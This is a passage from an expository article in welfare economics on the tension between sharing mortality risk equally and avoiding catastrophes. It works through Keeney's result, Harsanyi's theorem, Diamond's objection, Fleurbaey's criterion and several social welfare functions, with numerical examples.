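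This condition is stricter than the phrase "fixed dependence" suggests. Even independent risks violate it, because lowering Ann's risk also changes the chance that she and Cara both die. Keeney's case therefore needs its own proof.

It might seem enough to check that every pair of risks stays uncorrelated, but Bernard and colleagues give a counterexample. Ann, Bob and Cara have risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a transfer gives each of them a risk of 1/2. Every pair is uncorrelated both before and after. The death toll distributions are:

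| Number of deaths | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 4/16 |
| 1 | 8/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/16 | 12/16 |
| 3 | 2/16 | 0 |

After the transfer, there are four equally likely outcomes: nobody dies, Ann and Bob die, Ann and Cara die, or Bob and Cara die. Any two people die together with probability 1/4, as they would if each faced an independent risk of 1/2, but all three can never die together.

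The variance rises from 5/8 to 6/8, so a planner with the utility function −d² would prefer the original risks. A planner who wanted only to prevent three deaths would prefer the equal risks, which remove that possibility. Neither distribution is more catastrophic than the other. When all pairs are uncorrelated, an equalising transfer always increases the variance, but we can't tell from the pairwise correlations alone whether the toll has become more catastrophic.

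Even the variance becomes unpredictable if the policy can change how the risks of people outside the transfer are linked. The variance of the number of deaths between Ann and Bob can rise by at most 1 and fall by at most 2, however their correlation changes. The variance among everyone else has no fixed limit as the population grows, so a change in how their risks are linked can outweigh the effect of the transfer.

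If the variance among the others stays fixed, the effect of shifting risk between Ann and Bob depends on how closely they are linked to each other and how closely each is linked to the rest. Shifting risk onto someone whose death would coincide with many others tends to increase the overall variance, while shifting it away from such a person tends to reduce it, and this reduction may outweigh the effect that Keeney identified.

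### A navigation system in every car

Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system. It would make drivers' risks more equal by compensating for differences in driving skill and car safety. But a software bug could make the system fail in every car on the same day. The system would therefore increase both equity and the dependence between risks.

These two effects can differ greatly in size, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are a million drivers with independent risks. Half have a yearly risk of 1.5 in 10,000, and the other half have a risk of 0.5 in 10,000. A new system gives everyone a risk of 1 in 10,000, so expected deaths remain at 100. If the risks are still independent, the variance of the yearly toll rises from 99.9875 to 99.99, a change too small to notice.

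Now suppose that a tenth of each driver's new risk comes from a bug. The bug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking in any year, and it would kill one driver in ten. About 90 people die in a normal year, but about 100,000 die when the bug strikes. The variance in annual deaths is now about a million, although the correlation between any two drivers' deaths is only about 0.01. An analyst who looked at drivers two at a time could easily dismiss such a weak correlation.

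A bank that spreads its investments reduces its own chance of failure, but if many banks spread them in the same way, several may fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) show this in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* and suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

The same remedy would help with the cars. If ten unrelated systems each served a tenth of the drivers and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bug, all drivers would still face the same risk as with a single system. A bug would strike about ten times as often, but it would kill about 10,000 people instead of 100,000, and the variance in deaths would fall by roughly nine-tenths. The death toll would be far less catastrophic, though still much more so than if the cars shared no software.

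### When one policy can serve both aims

Bernard and colleagues conclude that planners must generally trade off avoiding catastrophes against sharing risk equally, but that in specific situations a policy can advance both aims. Such a policy has to weaken the links between people's risks while making the risks more equal.

Splitting up a hazard can make a catastrophe less likely and share risk more equally. For example, an explosives store beside a village of 100 people might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills them all, while a second village of 100 people is safe. The government replaces the store with two smaller ones, one beside each village. Each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill 50 of the 100 villagers at random. Expected deaths remain at 0.1 a year, and all 200 people now have a risk of 1 in 2,000. The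 chance of 100 deaths falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The split achieves both aims because the people who were most exposed would also have died together.

If no policy like this is available, it may still be possible to share risk without making the death toll worse. When a dangerous job needs one worker on every shift, a crew can share the risk by taking turns, with only one person exposed at a time. If the workers are equally likely to have an accident while doing the job, the probability of each death toll on a given shift is the same as if one person always did it.

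The rota works like the switched face of the die, and the method is general. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* that, for any number of people, any death toll distribution that is possible with unequal risks is still possible after an equalising transfer. The probability that Ann dies without Bob is p₁ − p₂ higher than the probability that Bob dies without Ann. This is always enough to let Bob die in Ann's place with probability δ, which completes the transfer without changing how many people die in any outcome.

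But more equal risks also make new distributions of the death toll possible, and some of them are worse. This matters if a planner knows each person's risk but not how the risks are linked. Blanchet and colleagues consider three people with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a planner with the utility function −d², where d is the number of deaths. If the risks are linked in the least catastrophic way, expected utility is −2.5 and stays the same when everyone's risk becomes 0.5. If they are linked in the most catastrophic way, it falls from −2.9 to −4.5, because the probability that all three people die rises to 0.5. A planner who prepares for the worst case therefore has a reason to keep the risks unequal.

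That reason is weaker when the worst case is less plausible. A planner can safely rule out a link that would kill cyclists in different cities all at once, but it would be reckless to rule out such a link for people who depend on the same dam or the same software. Blanchet and colleagues allow every link that is consistent with the individual risks, and they leave open how partial knowledge of the links would change their result.

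## Judging a risk before or after its outcome is known

Risk equity is an ex ante aim and catastrophe avoidance an ex post one, so their conflict is part of an older dispute in welfare economics about whether society should judge policies before or after their outcomes are known. Most of that literature concerns income and other goods rather than deaths, but its central result, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is incompatible with both aims.

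### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, present it, it has three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does society. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant. With equal weights, this is utilitarianism.

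Ann and Bob are enough to show how the theorem works. Suppose that each cares only about their own survival. Shared fate and opposite fates are then equally good for Ann, who has an even chance of living in both, and the same is true of Bob. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the Pareto principle in a form that covers such ties, so society must also regard the two prospects as equally good. If society's utility u depends only on the number of deaths, shared fate is worth ½u(0) + ½u(2) and opposite fates are worth u(1). Therefore

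u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) = 0.

The left-hand side is the bracketed expression from Keeney's proof. It had to be positive for society to prefer equal risks, and it is negative if society has a strictly concave utility function and so avoids catastrophes. The Pareto principle implies that it is zero. The same argument works if k other people are certain to die, so each death must count the same however many other people die. All four prospects are then equally good, because each has one expected death.

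Harsanyi regarded the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber think it is more accurately seen as exposing a tension between rationality, the ex ante Pareto principle and equity. Anyone who cares about equality has to give up one of the two assumptions about society. Ex ante egalitarians keep the Pareto principle and apply their dislike of inequality to people's expected utilities. This supports risk equity, but society no longer maximises expected utility. Ex post egalitarians keep expected utility for society and apply their dislike of inequality to each possible outcome, but they may reject a policy that everyone prefers.

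Relaxing the other assumptions does little to avoid the conclusion. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches a similar one without assuming expected utility for either individuals or society. Its proof uses two weak dominance conditions, one over possible states of the world and one over individuals. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) looks for rules that respect what people agree on even when they cannot rank every pair of prospects.

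The theorem depends on known probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can endorse the ex ante and ex post criteria together under risk, when probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, when they are not. One reason is that people may agree on a policy only because they disagree about the facts. Suppose someone offers Ann and Bob a large payment to accept a hazard that will kill exactly one of them. Both accept because each is sure the other will die. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for society to approve.

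### Diamond's objection

In 1967, Peter Diamond used the choice between fixed victim and opposite fates to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. He accepted that individuals maximise expected utility but denied that society should. Harsanyi's theorem implies that choosing Ann outright is as good as tossing a coin, but only the coin toss gives both people what Diamond called "a fair shake".

In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) call the preference for the toss "Diamond Fairness" and point out that it conflicts with State Dominance, a principle much weaker than expected utility: if two prospects have equally good outcomes however the world turns out, the prospects are equally good. Whichever way the coin lands, one person dies, and society considers Ann's death no worse than Bob's, so the principle rules out preferring the toss. Replacing expected utility with another theory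 of risk will not help Diamond if the new theory also satisfies State Dominance, as rank-dependent utility theory does, even though it allows people to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble.

Dropping dominance altogether can lead an egalitarian to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse by their own standards, as an example adapted from Fleurbaey shows. Ann and Bob can each have a well-being of 2 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 4.2 and which gets 0. The toss gives each an expected well-being of 2.1, so an ex ante egalitarian chooses it. But one of them will certainly end up with 4.2 and the other with 0, which the same egalitarian may well judge worse than 2 each. Fleurbaey's real-world version is a change in climate that will either help the high latitudes and harm the tropics or do the reverse. Since everyone might gain, nobody's expected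 utility may fall, and an ex ante egalitarian would then call the change harmless while knowing that it will make the distribution of well-being much worse.

#### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

Broome replied to Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully, so that they include the fairness of the lottery. The two procedures then no longer have equally good outcomes, and State Dominance allows society to prefer the toss.

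One could object that this reply puts a judgement about society into a measure of one person's well-being. Fleurbaey objects to building society's dislike of inequality into individual utilities, but he sees no such problem with lotteries. Whether Ann had a chance of living is a fact about Ann, while the gap between her fate and Bob's depends on both of them.

Bradley and Stefánsson think Broome's reply is partly right, but they doubt that it settles the matter. Anyone who uses it still has to explain how to redescribe the outcomes and check that the new descriptions don't lead to contradictions. For instance, expected utility theory normally allows any outcome to have any probability, but "Ann dies after a fair toss" cannot be the certain result of a prospect, since she might have survived a fair toss. The reply also leaves open how bad it is to die without having had a chance of surviving,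 which a planner needs to know before deciding whether a fair procedure is worth even a small increase in expected deaths.

#### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin has landed and Ann has lost. Her chance of living is now zero and Bob's is one, as under fixed victim. A planner who preferred a toss to fixed victim therefore seems to have the same reason to toss again, and again after each new toss. Roger Myerson raised this problem in 1981.

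Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that decisions can depend on the past. As Fleurbaey reports their view, the planner compares people's expected utilities only at the relevant time, and doesn't need to hold another toss once a fair one has taken place.

This fits ordinary practice, in which the loser of a fair draw has no right to a second one. But the planner then needs to know whether a lottery has already been held, because that can change the right decision even when the risks people face now are the same. It is also unclear at what point in time risks should be compared. A government could say that people born below an unsafe dam have already lost a fair lottery over where to be born, so their extra risk needs no correction. A supporter of risk equity needs a reason to reject that argument while accepting that a coin toss settles matters between Ann and Bob.

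#### Chances as goods

Bradley and Stefánsson find that if society does respect people's own prospects, the coin toss is justified only when the planner is more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk. Suppose that $100 can go to either Ann or Bob, and that each of them considers an even chance of the money as good as $40 for certain. By the Pareto principle, tossing a coin for the money is then as good as giving each of them $40. The planner will therefore prefer the coin toss to simply giving one of them the $100 if she thinks the latter is only as good as giving each of them $30, but not if she puts the figure at $45.

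If people dislike risk enough, a lottery can even reduce the total good. In another of their examples, two patients need the same kidney, and each values a half chance of getting it only a quarter as much as getting it for certain. A lottery then does them half as much good in total as giving the kidney to one of them outright. By the same arithmetic, a planner who considered only the sum of the values of people's prospects would choose fixed victim over opposite fates.

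Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which chances are themselves goods, and each extra bit of chance is usually worth less than the one before. Going from no chance of survival to an even chance then matters more than going from an even chance to certainty. If an even chance is worth 0.6 of certain survival, the two even chances in opposite fates are worth 1.2 in total, while the one certain survival in fixed victim is worth 1. They point out that the same assumption explains why many people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, so they did not invent it to justify lotteries. They also argue that having a chance can be good for people who do not care about it.

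This gives risk equity a basis independent of the number of deaths, so it avoids Keeney's inference from fairness to a liking for risk, which Broome criticised. It does not always favour equal chances, though. If people would benefit equally from a prize but differ in how they value chances of getting it, an uneven lottery may do more good in total than an even one. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this result, but add that planners will rarely know enough about such differences to act on them, and that rewarding a taste for risk would encourage people to be less careful.

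### Equal outcomes also conflict with avoiding catastrophes

Equality of outcomes, like risk equity, conflicts with catastrophe avoidance, because it favours people living or dying together over some living while others die. In Stefánsson's village with only two doctors, that means accepting an even chance of losing both.

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. If the defect is fatal, each person has a one in four risk of dying however the family splits up. If they fly separately, one of them will die and three will grieve, whereas if they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all four die and otherwise nobody does. Schelling thought that society should encourage them to take the same plane, because this nearly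 eliminates the prospect of bereavement. Rheinberger and Treich contrast the family with the US President and Vice President, who fly separately so that a single crash cannot kill both.

For any group, one way to measure the inequality of an outcome is to count the pairs of people in which one dies and the other lives. If N people share m expected deaths, the expected number of such pairs is

m(N − m) − variance of the death toll.

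With m fixed, any increase in the variance reduces the expected number of unequal pairs by the same amount, so by this measure outcomes can be made more equal only by increasing the variance. For Schelling's family, where m(N − m) is 3, flying separately gives a variance of 0 and three unequal pairs, each of which is a bereavement. Flying two by two gives a variance of 1 and an average of two unequal pairs. Flying together gives a variance of 3 and no unequal pairs.

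However, the aircraft case doesn't show that equality of outcomes matters in itself. Grief harms the survivors, so a planner who wanted only to reduce suffering would also put the family on one plane. The village and presidency cases also don't show that avoiding catastrophes matters in itself, because patients and citizens would suffer if both people died. A cleaner test would involve two strangers whom nobody depends on or would miss. Anyone who still wanted them to share the same fate would have to argue that it is unfair for one to live while the other dies, and anyone who opposed this would have to argue that two deaths are more than twice as bad as one.

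In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* (2012), Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey found more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims at once when the only outcomes are life and death than when well-being can take any value. For example, in Keeney's proof, an equalising transfer between two people's independent risks also makes their outcomes more equal, because it lowers the chance that exactly one of them dies. Only catastrophe avoidance counts against the transfer. When risks are linked, people can have equal chances but unequal outcomes, as they do in opposite fates.

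### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey looked for a way to judge risky policies that could take inequality into account without the faults of existing approaches. Ex ante egalitarianism can favour a policy even when it ranks every possible result of that policy as worse. The usual form of ex post egalitarianism applies a concave function to each person's well-being, adds up the results and takes the expected value. This can reject a gamble that everyone favours, even when no inequality can occur. Suppose a coin toss will give everyone either 4.2 or 0, and the alternative is 2 each for certain. The coin toss gives everyone higher expected well-being, and both options leave everyone equally well off. But with a square-root function, the coin toss scores about 1.02 per person and the certain 2 scores about 1.41, so the criterion favours the certain 2.

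To avoid both faults, Fleurbaey proposes three axioms:

1. **Dominance.** If one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state of the world, the prospect is at least as good.
2. **Pareto for equal risk.** If two prospects both guarantee that everyone fares equally well, and one gives everyone a higher expected utility, that one is better.
3. **Pareto for no risk.** If two prospects involve no risk and everyone is better off in one of them, that one is better.

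Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows what will happen. If the adviser would recommend the same policy in every state of the world, the planner can infer that recommendation, and it would be odd not to follow it. Pareto for equal risk is appealing for smaller groups because people who are sure to share the same fate are like one person taking a gamble, but it is harder to accept if the risk threatens all of humanity.

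These axioms largely determine how to rank prospects. An outcome's equally distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. Pareto for no risk, together with a continuity condition, ensures that this level exists. By dominance, replacing every outcome with its equivalent leaves the prospect as good as before. Everyone then faces the same gamble, so Pareto for equal risk implies that society should rank prospects by their expected equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey derived the maximisation of an expected value by applying the Pareto principle to equal risks, rather than assuming it.

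The axioms don't determine how much inequality matters. One common formula for the equivalent is φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n], where u₁ to uₙ are the well-being levels of the n people. A more strongly curved φ gives more weight to the worse off. Suppose φ is the square root, and let living count as 1 and dying as 0. If both Ann and Bob live, the equivalent is 1, and if both die it is 0. If one dies, the average of the square roots is ½, and squaring it gives 0.25, so the outcome is a quarter as good as if both had lived.

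| Prospect | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent risks | ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0 | 0.375 |
| Opposite fates | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed victim | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |

If φ were a straight line, all four would score 0.5, as they do for a utilitarian. With the square root, the most catastrophic prospect comes first. For N people and m expected deaths, the score is

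(1 − m/N)² + variance of the death toll/N²,

so for a given m, a higher variance always raises the score. Opposite fates and fixed victim tie because the criterion ignores who was at risk beforehand, unless the measure of well-being already includes having had a fair chance. Even so, the criterion ranks independent risks of one half above fixed victim, in line with Keeney's theorem.

Fleurbaey applies the criterion to hazards that may kill two people. Removing the hazard would raise the score to 1, a gain of 0.75 for opposite fates, 0.625 for independent risks and 0.5 for shared fate. So it is most urgent to remove a hazard that is certain to kill someone and least urgent to remove one that kills both people or neither. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that certain deaths are less acceptable than hazards that may well kill nobody. The low priority of shared fate seems less intuitive, but Fleurbaey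 attributes that impression to the "illusion" of catastrophe avoidance and notes that such a hazard is the least likely to kill anyone.

### What the criterion gives up

The criterion defers to people's own judgements of their prospects only when everyone is certain to fare equally well. Fleurbaey argues that the full Pareto principle gives too much weight to preferences that rest on ignorance. Suppose a coin will decide which of two people gets 4 and which gets 0. Each may consider the gamble as good as 2 for certain, but if they knew how the coin would land, one would want the gamble and the other would not. The planner already knows that one will win and one will lose, and which of them wins is irrelevant to an impartial judgement. If the coin will instead give both people 4 or both people 0, the planner knows no more than they do about how they will fare and has no reason to overrule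 them.

Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve have also argued that what matters is whether people agree after the uncertainty is resolved. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) discusses their objection to relying on ex ante agreement and makes an exception for cases where the "utilities" are scores for an algorithm's fairness or accuracy. A bad result on one of these scores is not a loss to any particular person, so ex ante agreement between the scores is less suspect. This suggests that the objection depends on there being separate people who will win or lose.

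But overruling preferences that people form without knowing the outcome can be hard to defend. Suppose that a disease has a 1.5 per cent chance of killing all 100 residents of an island and otherwise harms nobody. A vaccine would remove the threat but would certainly kill one resident, and nobody can predict which. Vaccination cuts everyone's risk from 1.5 to 1 per cent and expected deaths from 1.5 to 1, so every resident wants it. Yet with the square-root function, the island scores 0.985 without the vaccine and 0.99², or about 0.98, with it. The criterion therefore ranks a policy that makes everyone safer below doing nothing. With a function closer to a straight line, vaccination would score higher here, but with any strictly concave function, a vaccine that reduced the risk by a small enough amount would still score lower than doing nothing.

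Fleurbaey acknowledges another serious difficulty, with people whom a decision does not affect. Suppose Bob has a well-being of 2 whatever happens. Ann can also have 2 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 4.01 and 0.01. The gamble raises her expected well-being slightly and does not affect Bob. But with the square-root function, it lowers the score from 2 to about 1.75, because the gamble is sure to make the two of them unequal.

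It might seem easy to add a principle that lets people take a shared risk when it benefits them and leaves everyone else unaffected. But Fleurbaey proves that this principle and dominance together lead back to a weighted sum of utilities, and so rule out any concern for inequality. The principle approves Ann's gamble over 2 each for certain. It also ranks 2 each for certain above a coin toss that gives both people 2.99 or both 0.99, since the toss has an expected value of only 1.99. Ann's gamble must therefore be better than the toss. Now compare their outcomes. On heads, Ann's gamble gives 4.01 to her and 2 to Bob, while the toss gives each of them 2.99. On tails, the gamble gives 0.01 and 2, and the toss gives each 0.99. Either way, the toss achieves perfect equality at a cost of 0.03 in total well-being. Anyone who thinks that equality is worth this price must prefer the toss on heads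 and on tails, and therefore, by dominance, overall. (If someone cares less about equality, a smaller price produces the same contradiction.)

In practice, the only people a decision certainly cannot affect are the dead. So the criterion's evaluation of a risk people face today can depend on how well past generations lived, which seems hard to justify. But leaving out the dead makes the evaluation depend on when the planner makes it. Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable to worry about falling below the living standards of earlier generations, as advocates of sustainability do. Under a version of the criterion that weights people by their rank from worst off to best off, past generations don't count against a risk if those who take it are sure to remain better off than their ancestors.

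Fleurbaey and Zuber later extended the method to other measures of well-being, including some that do not depend on people's attitudes to risk. Applying it to climate change, they found that if a catastrophe's victims would be worse off than the present generation, society may be willing to pay more than a utilitarian would to prevent it, but less if the victims would still be better off. The criterion can therefore support strong precautions against a disaster, even though it ranks a shared fate highest when expected deaths are equal.

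## Which welfare functions satisfy which aim

Fleurbaey's criterion is one of many social welfare functions, rules that combine everyone's well-being into one number for ranking policies. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares several others with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Some of these methods favour risk equity and some can avoid catastrophes, but none does both. The examples below count living as 1 and dying as 0, and assume everyone is equally wealthy unless noted otherwise.

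### Three standard functions

Let uᵢₛ be person i's well-being in state of the world s, which has probability πₛ, and let Uᵢ be that person's expected well-being. The utilitarian function adds up expected well-being:

W = Σᵢ Uᵢ.

Shared fate, opposite fates and fixed victim all score 1, because each leaves one expected survivor. The function is neutral about both aims.

Prioritarian functions apply a strictly concave function g to well-being before adding it up, so that gains for the worse off count for more. The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected well-being:

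W = Σᵢ g(Uᵢ).

If g is the square root, shared fate and opposite fates both score 2√½, or about 1.41, while fixed victim scores √0 + √1 = 1. An equalising transfer raises one person's expected well-being by as much as it lowers another's. A concave g gives more weight to the gain because it goes to the person with worse prospects, so the function satisfies risk equity. It is neutral about catastrophe because it ranks shared fate and opposite fates equally.

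The ex post version applies g to what happens to each person in each state:

W = Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ).

All three prospects now score g(1) + g(0), which equals 1 when g is the square root. In each state, a person is either alive or dead, so g can only change how much better living is than dying, and that difference is the same for everybody. A planner who uses this function to help the worse off will rank these prospects as a utilitarian would.

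Differences in wealth can stop a prioritarian function from favouring more equal risks, because a richer person may have more to lose by dying, and this can outweigh the priority given to the poorer person. Adler and colleagues find that the ex ante prioritarian function favours equalising transfers of risk regardless of wealth only if g is the logarithm and money has no value after death. If money has no value after death, expected well-being is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of wealth. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so wealth has no effect on the value of a transfer. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any policy under which someone is certain to die ranks below every policy that gives everyone some chance of survival, however small.

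### Why the standard functions are neutral about catastrophe

All three functions are additively separable, meaning they add up one term per person that depends only on that person's own risk and wealth. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in an earlier version of *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, attribute the functions' neutrality to this separability. Ann's term is the same whether Bob dies with her or survives her, so the total cannot depend on whether their deaths coincide.

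The same holds for any number of people. Suppose there are N people and N equally likely states of the world. Under one policy, a different person dies in each state. Under another, all N people die in one state and nobody dies in the rest. Everyone's risk is 1/N under either policy, so any additively separable function ranks the two policies equally.

Rheinberger and Treich point out that the main economic models of climate change, such as DICE and PAGE, typically use a utilitarian function and so are neutral in this sense too. These models treat a large loss of income as more than proportionally bad for the person who suffers it, but that is different from catastrophe avoidance, which concerns how many people lose at once.

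A function that is neutral between linked and unlinked deaths can still rank more catastrophic policies higher for other reasons. When risks are independent, the ex ante prioritarian function ranks every equalising transfer as an improvement, and each one makes the death toll more catastrophic.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis measures the benefit of safety in money, usually with the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount that would compensate someone for a small change in their risk of dying, divided by that change. If people would pay $80 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, their VSL is $8 million, roughly the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote.

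Agencies normally multiply the expected number of deaths by an average value of a statistical life. Removing the hazard is therefore worth $8 million in shared fate, opposite fates and fixed victim. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss a larger example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, so eliminating any one of them would be worth $1.6 billion. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

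Replacing the average with each person's own VSL would not meet Sunstein's objection. If p is the person's chance of surviving and c is their wealth, then

VSL = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p u′(c) + (1 − p) v′(c)],

where u and v are the utility of wealth when alive and when dead, and u′ and v′ are the value of a little more wealth in each case. The formula contains only one person's risk and wealth, so adding up people's valuations again gives a separable measure.

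Individual valuations affect risk equity. Economists usually assume that extra money is worth less to people if they die, so those in greater danger are willing to pay more for safety (the "dead-anyway effect"). If money has no value after death, someone with a 50% chance of dying has twice the value of a statistical life (VSL) of an equally wealthy person who is safe.

Whether this leads cost-benefit analysis to favour equal risks depends on how the analyst measures gains and losses. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have wealth c, which gives them utility √c if they are alive and none if they are dead. Under the existing policy, Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live. A new policy would instead give each of them a one-half risk of death. One measure, the equivalent variation, is the change in wealth under the existing policy that would be as good or bad for a person as the new policy.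 No payment could be as good for Ann as a chance to live, so her gain is infinite. Bob's loss is equivalent to losing three-quarters of his wealth, so the new policy passes the cost-benefit test.

A second method, the compensating variation, measures the payment under the new policy that would leave each person exactly as well off as before. Ann could pay at most her entire wealth, c, while Bob would need to receive 3c, so the policy now fails by 2c.

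Adler and colleagues prove that equivalent variations favour equalising transfers between equally wealthy people, but only when the transfer starts from the status quo. In one of their examples, two people with an income of 100 each have a 0.3 chance of survival. One policy would change their chances to 0.1 and 0.9, and another to 0.4 and 0.6. Both result in the same expected deaths, and the second makes the risks more equal, but its value measured by equivalent variations is 232, compared with 687 for the first.

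### Transforming the total

Adler and colleagues also consider functions that add up well-being in each state, apply an increasing function h to the total, and only then average over the states:

W = Σₛ πₛ h(Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ)).

W is a transformed utilitarian function if g is linear and a transformed prioritarian one if g is concave. When everyone is equally wealthy, we can set g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0, so the total in each state is the number of survivors. With N people and D deaths, W is then the expected value of h(N − D). If h is the square root, W is ½√2, or about 0.71, for shared fate and 1 for the other two prospects.

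Such a function avoids catastrophes exactly when h is strictly concave. A mean-preserving spread in the number of deaths, which makes the death toll more catastrophic, spreads out the number of survivors equally and so lowers the expected value of any strictly concave h.

To prove the converse, suppose that h is not strictly concave over the possible numbers of survivors. There must then be some number k for which

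h(k − 1) + h(k + 1) ≥ 2h(k).

The function fails to avoid catastrophes because it scores an even chance of k − 1 or k + 1 survivors at least as high as k survivors for certain, although the even chance has a more catastrophic death toll.

Keeney's narrower definition leads to almost the same answer. A strictly concave h satisfies it, because the narrower definition covers only some of the comparisons in the wider one. Conversely, if one death must be less than half as bad as two in a population of any size, then

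h(N) − h(N − 1) < h(N − 1) − h(N − 2)

for every N, which means that h is strictly concave. For a single fixed population, however, some functions that are not concave throughout also pass Keeney's test.

In Rheinberger and Treich's simple model of safety spending, everyone pays for measures that reduce each victim's loss. A utilitarian planner's budget depends only on the expected number of victims, and a planner with a concave h spends more. Whether she spends more on a hazard the more catastrophic it is depends on further details of h, because everyone pays for the measures whether or not the hazard occurs.

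#### Why no transformation also gives risk equity

When risks are independent, every equalising transfer widens the probability distribution of the number of deaths, and so of the number of survivors. A strictly concave h therefore avoids catastrophes but makes every such transfer reduce welfare, while a strictly convex h does the reverse.

Even a convex h does not guarantee risk equity when risks are linked. The 2012 version gives an example with three possible outcomes: only Ann survives, only Bob survives, or neither does. Suppose Bob is more likely to survive than Ann, and a policy shifts some probability from his survival to hers. Their chances become more equal, but the probability of one survivor stays the same. Since h applies only to the total, the score does not change, whatever the shape of h.

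Keeney began with a utility function over the number of deaths. Adler and colleagues extend his result to functions based on each person's well-being, including those that give priority to the worse off. They also show that the methods that favour risk equity most reliably, ex ante prioritarianism and cost-benefit analysis with equivalent variations, fail to avoid catastrophes because they are separable. This failure does not depend on Keeney's assumption of independent risks. These results cover particular families of functions and do not rule out every rule. For instance, a planner could combine separate terms for equity and the death toll.

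### A multiplicative function

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, use a function that multiplies people's terms instead of adding them:

W = Σₛ πₛ (1/ε)[1 − Πᵢ(1 − εuᵢₛ)].

The symbol Π stands for a product over everyone in the population, and ε is a constant chosen so that εuᵢₛ is always less than 1. When people either live or die, k survivors are worth

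1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹.

With ε = ½, the first survivor counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼ and so on. Saving one person therefore matters most when few others survive. Shared fate scores half of 1.5, or 0.75, while opposite fates and fixed victim score 1. The function avoids catastrophes when ε is between 0 and 1, and favours them when ε is negative. As ε approaches 0, it approaches the utilitarian function.

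The table gives the scores and verdicts for all these methods and for Fleurbaey's criterion. Scores are comparable only within a row. For cost-benefit analysis, the scores are the value of removing the hazard.

| Method | Shared fate | Opposite fates | Fixed victim | Risk equity | Catastrophe avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian, g = square root | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Yes | Neutral |
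| Ex post prioritarian, g = square root | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Transformed utilitarian, h = square root | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | No; opposes it if risks are independent | Yes |
| Transformed utilitarian, h = square | 2 | 1 | 1 | Only if risks are independent | No; favours catastrophes |
| Fleurbaey's criterion, φ = square root | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Only if risks are independent | No; favours catastrophes |
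| Bommier and Zuber, ε = ½ | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | No; opposes it if risks are independent | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis, average VSL | 1 VSL | 1 VSL | 1 VSL | Neutral | Neutral |

### The price of dropping separability

A welfare function that favors avoiding catastrophes must make the value of saving one person depend on what happens to others. Adler and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, Jane and Sally, who each have a well-being of 10 if they live and 5 if they die (because they care about what they leave behind). In one state of the world, which has probability 0.25, Joe will die unless a policy saves him. The planner measures welfare as the logarithm of total well-being. If Jane and Sally also die in that state, saving Joe raises the total from 15 to 20, which adds 0.072 to expected welfare. If they survive, saving him raises the total from 25 to 30, which adds only 0.046, even though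 his own risk falls by the same amount.

Anyone who wants to avoid catastrophes should welcome this result, since on their view a death is worse when it coincides with two others. A ranking can also depend on people whom no available policy affects, as it can under Fleurbaey's criterion, and this is harder to accept. Suppose that one treatment is certain to save exactly one of Ann and Bob, while another has a 60 per cent chance of saving both and otherwise saves neither. If the planner counts only them and h is the square root, the first treatment scores 1 and the second about 0.85. If the planner also counts 100 people who will live whatever happens, the first scores about 10.05 and the second about 10.06, so the second ranks higher.

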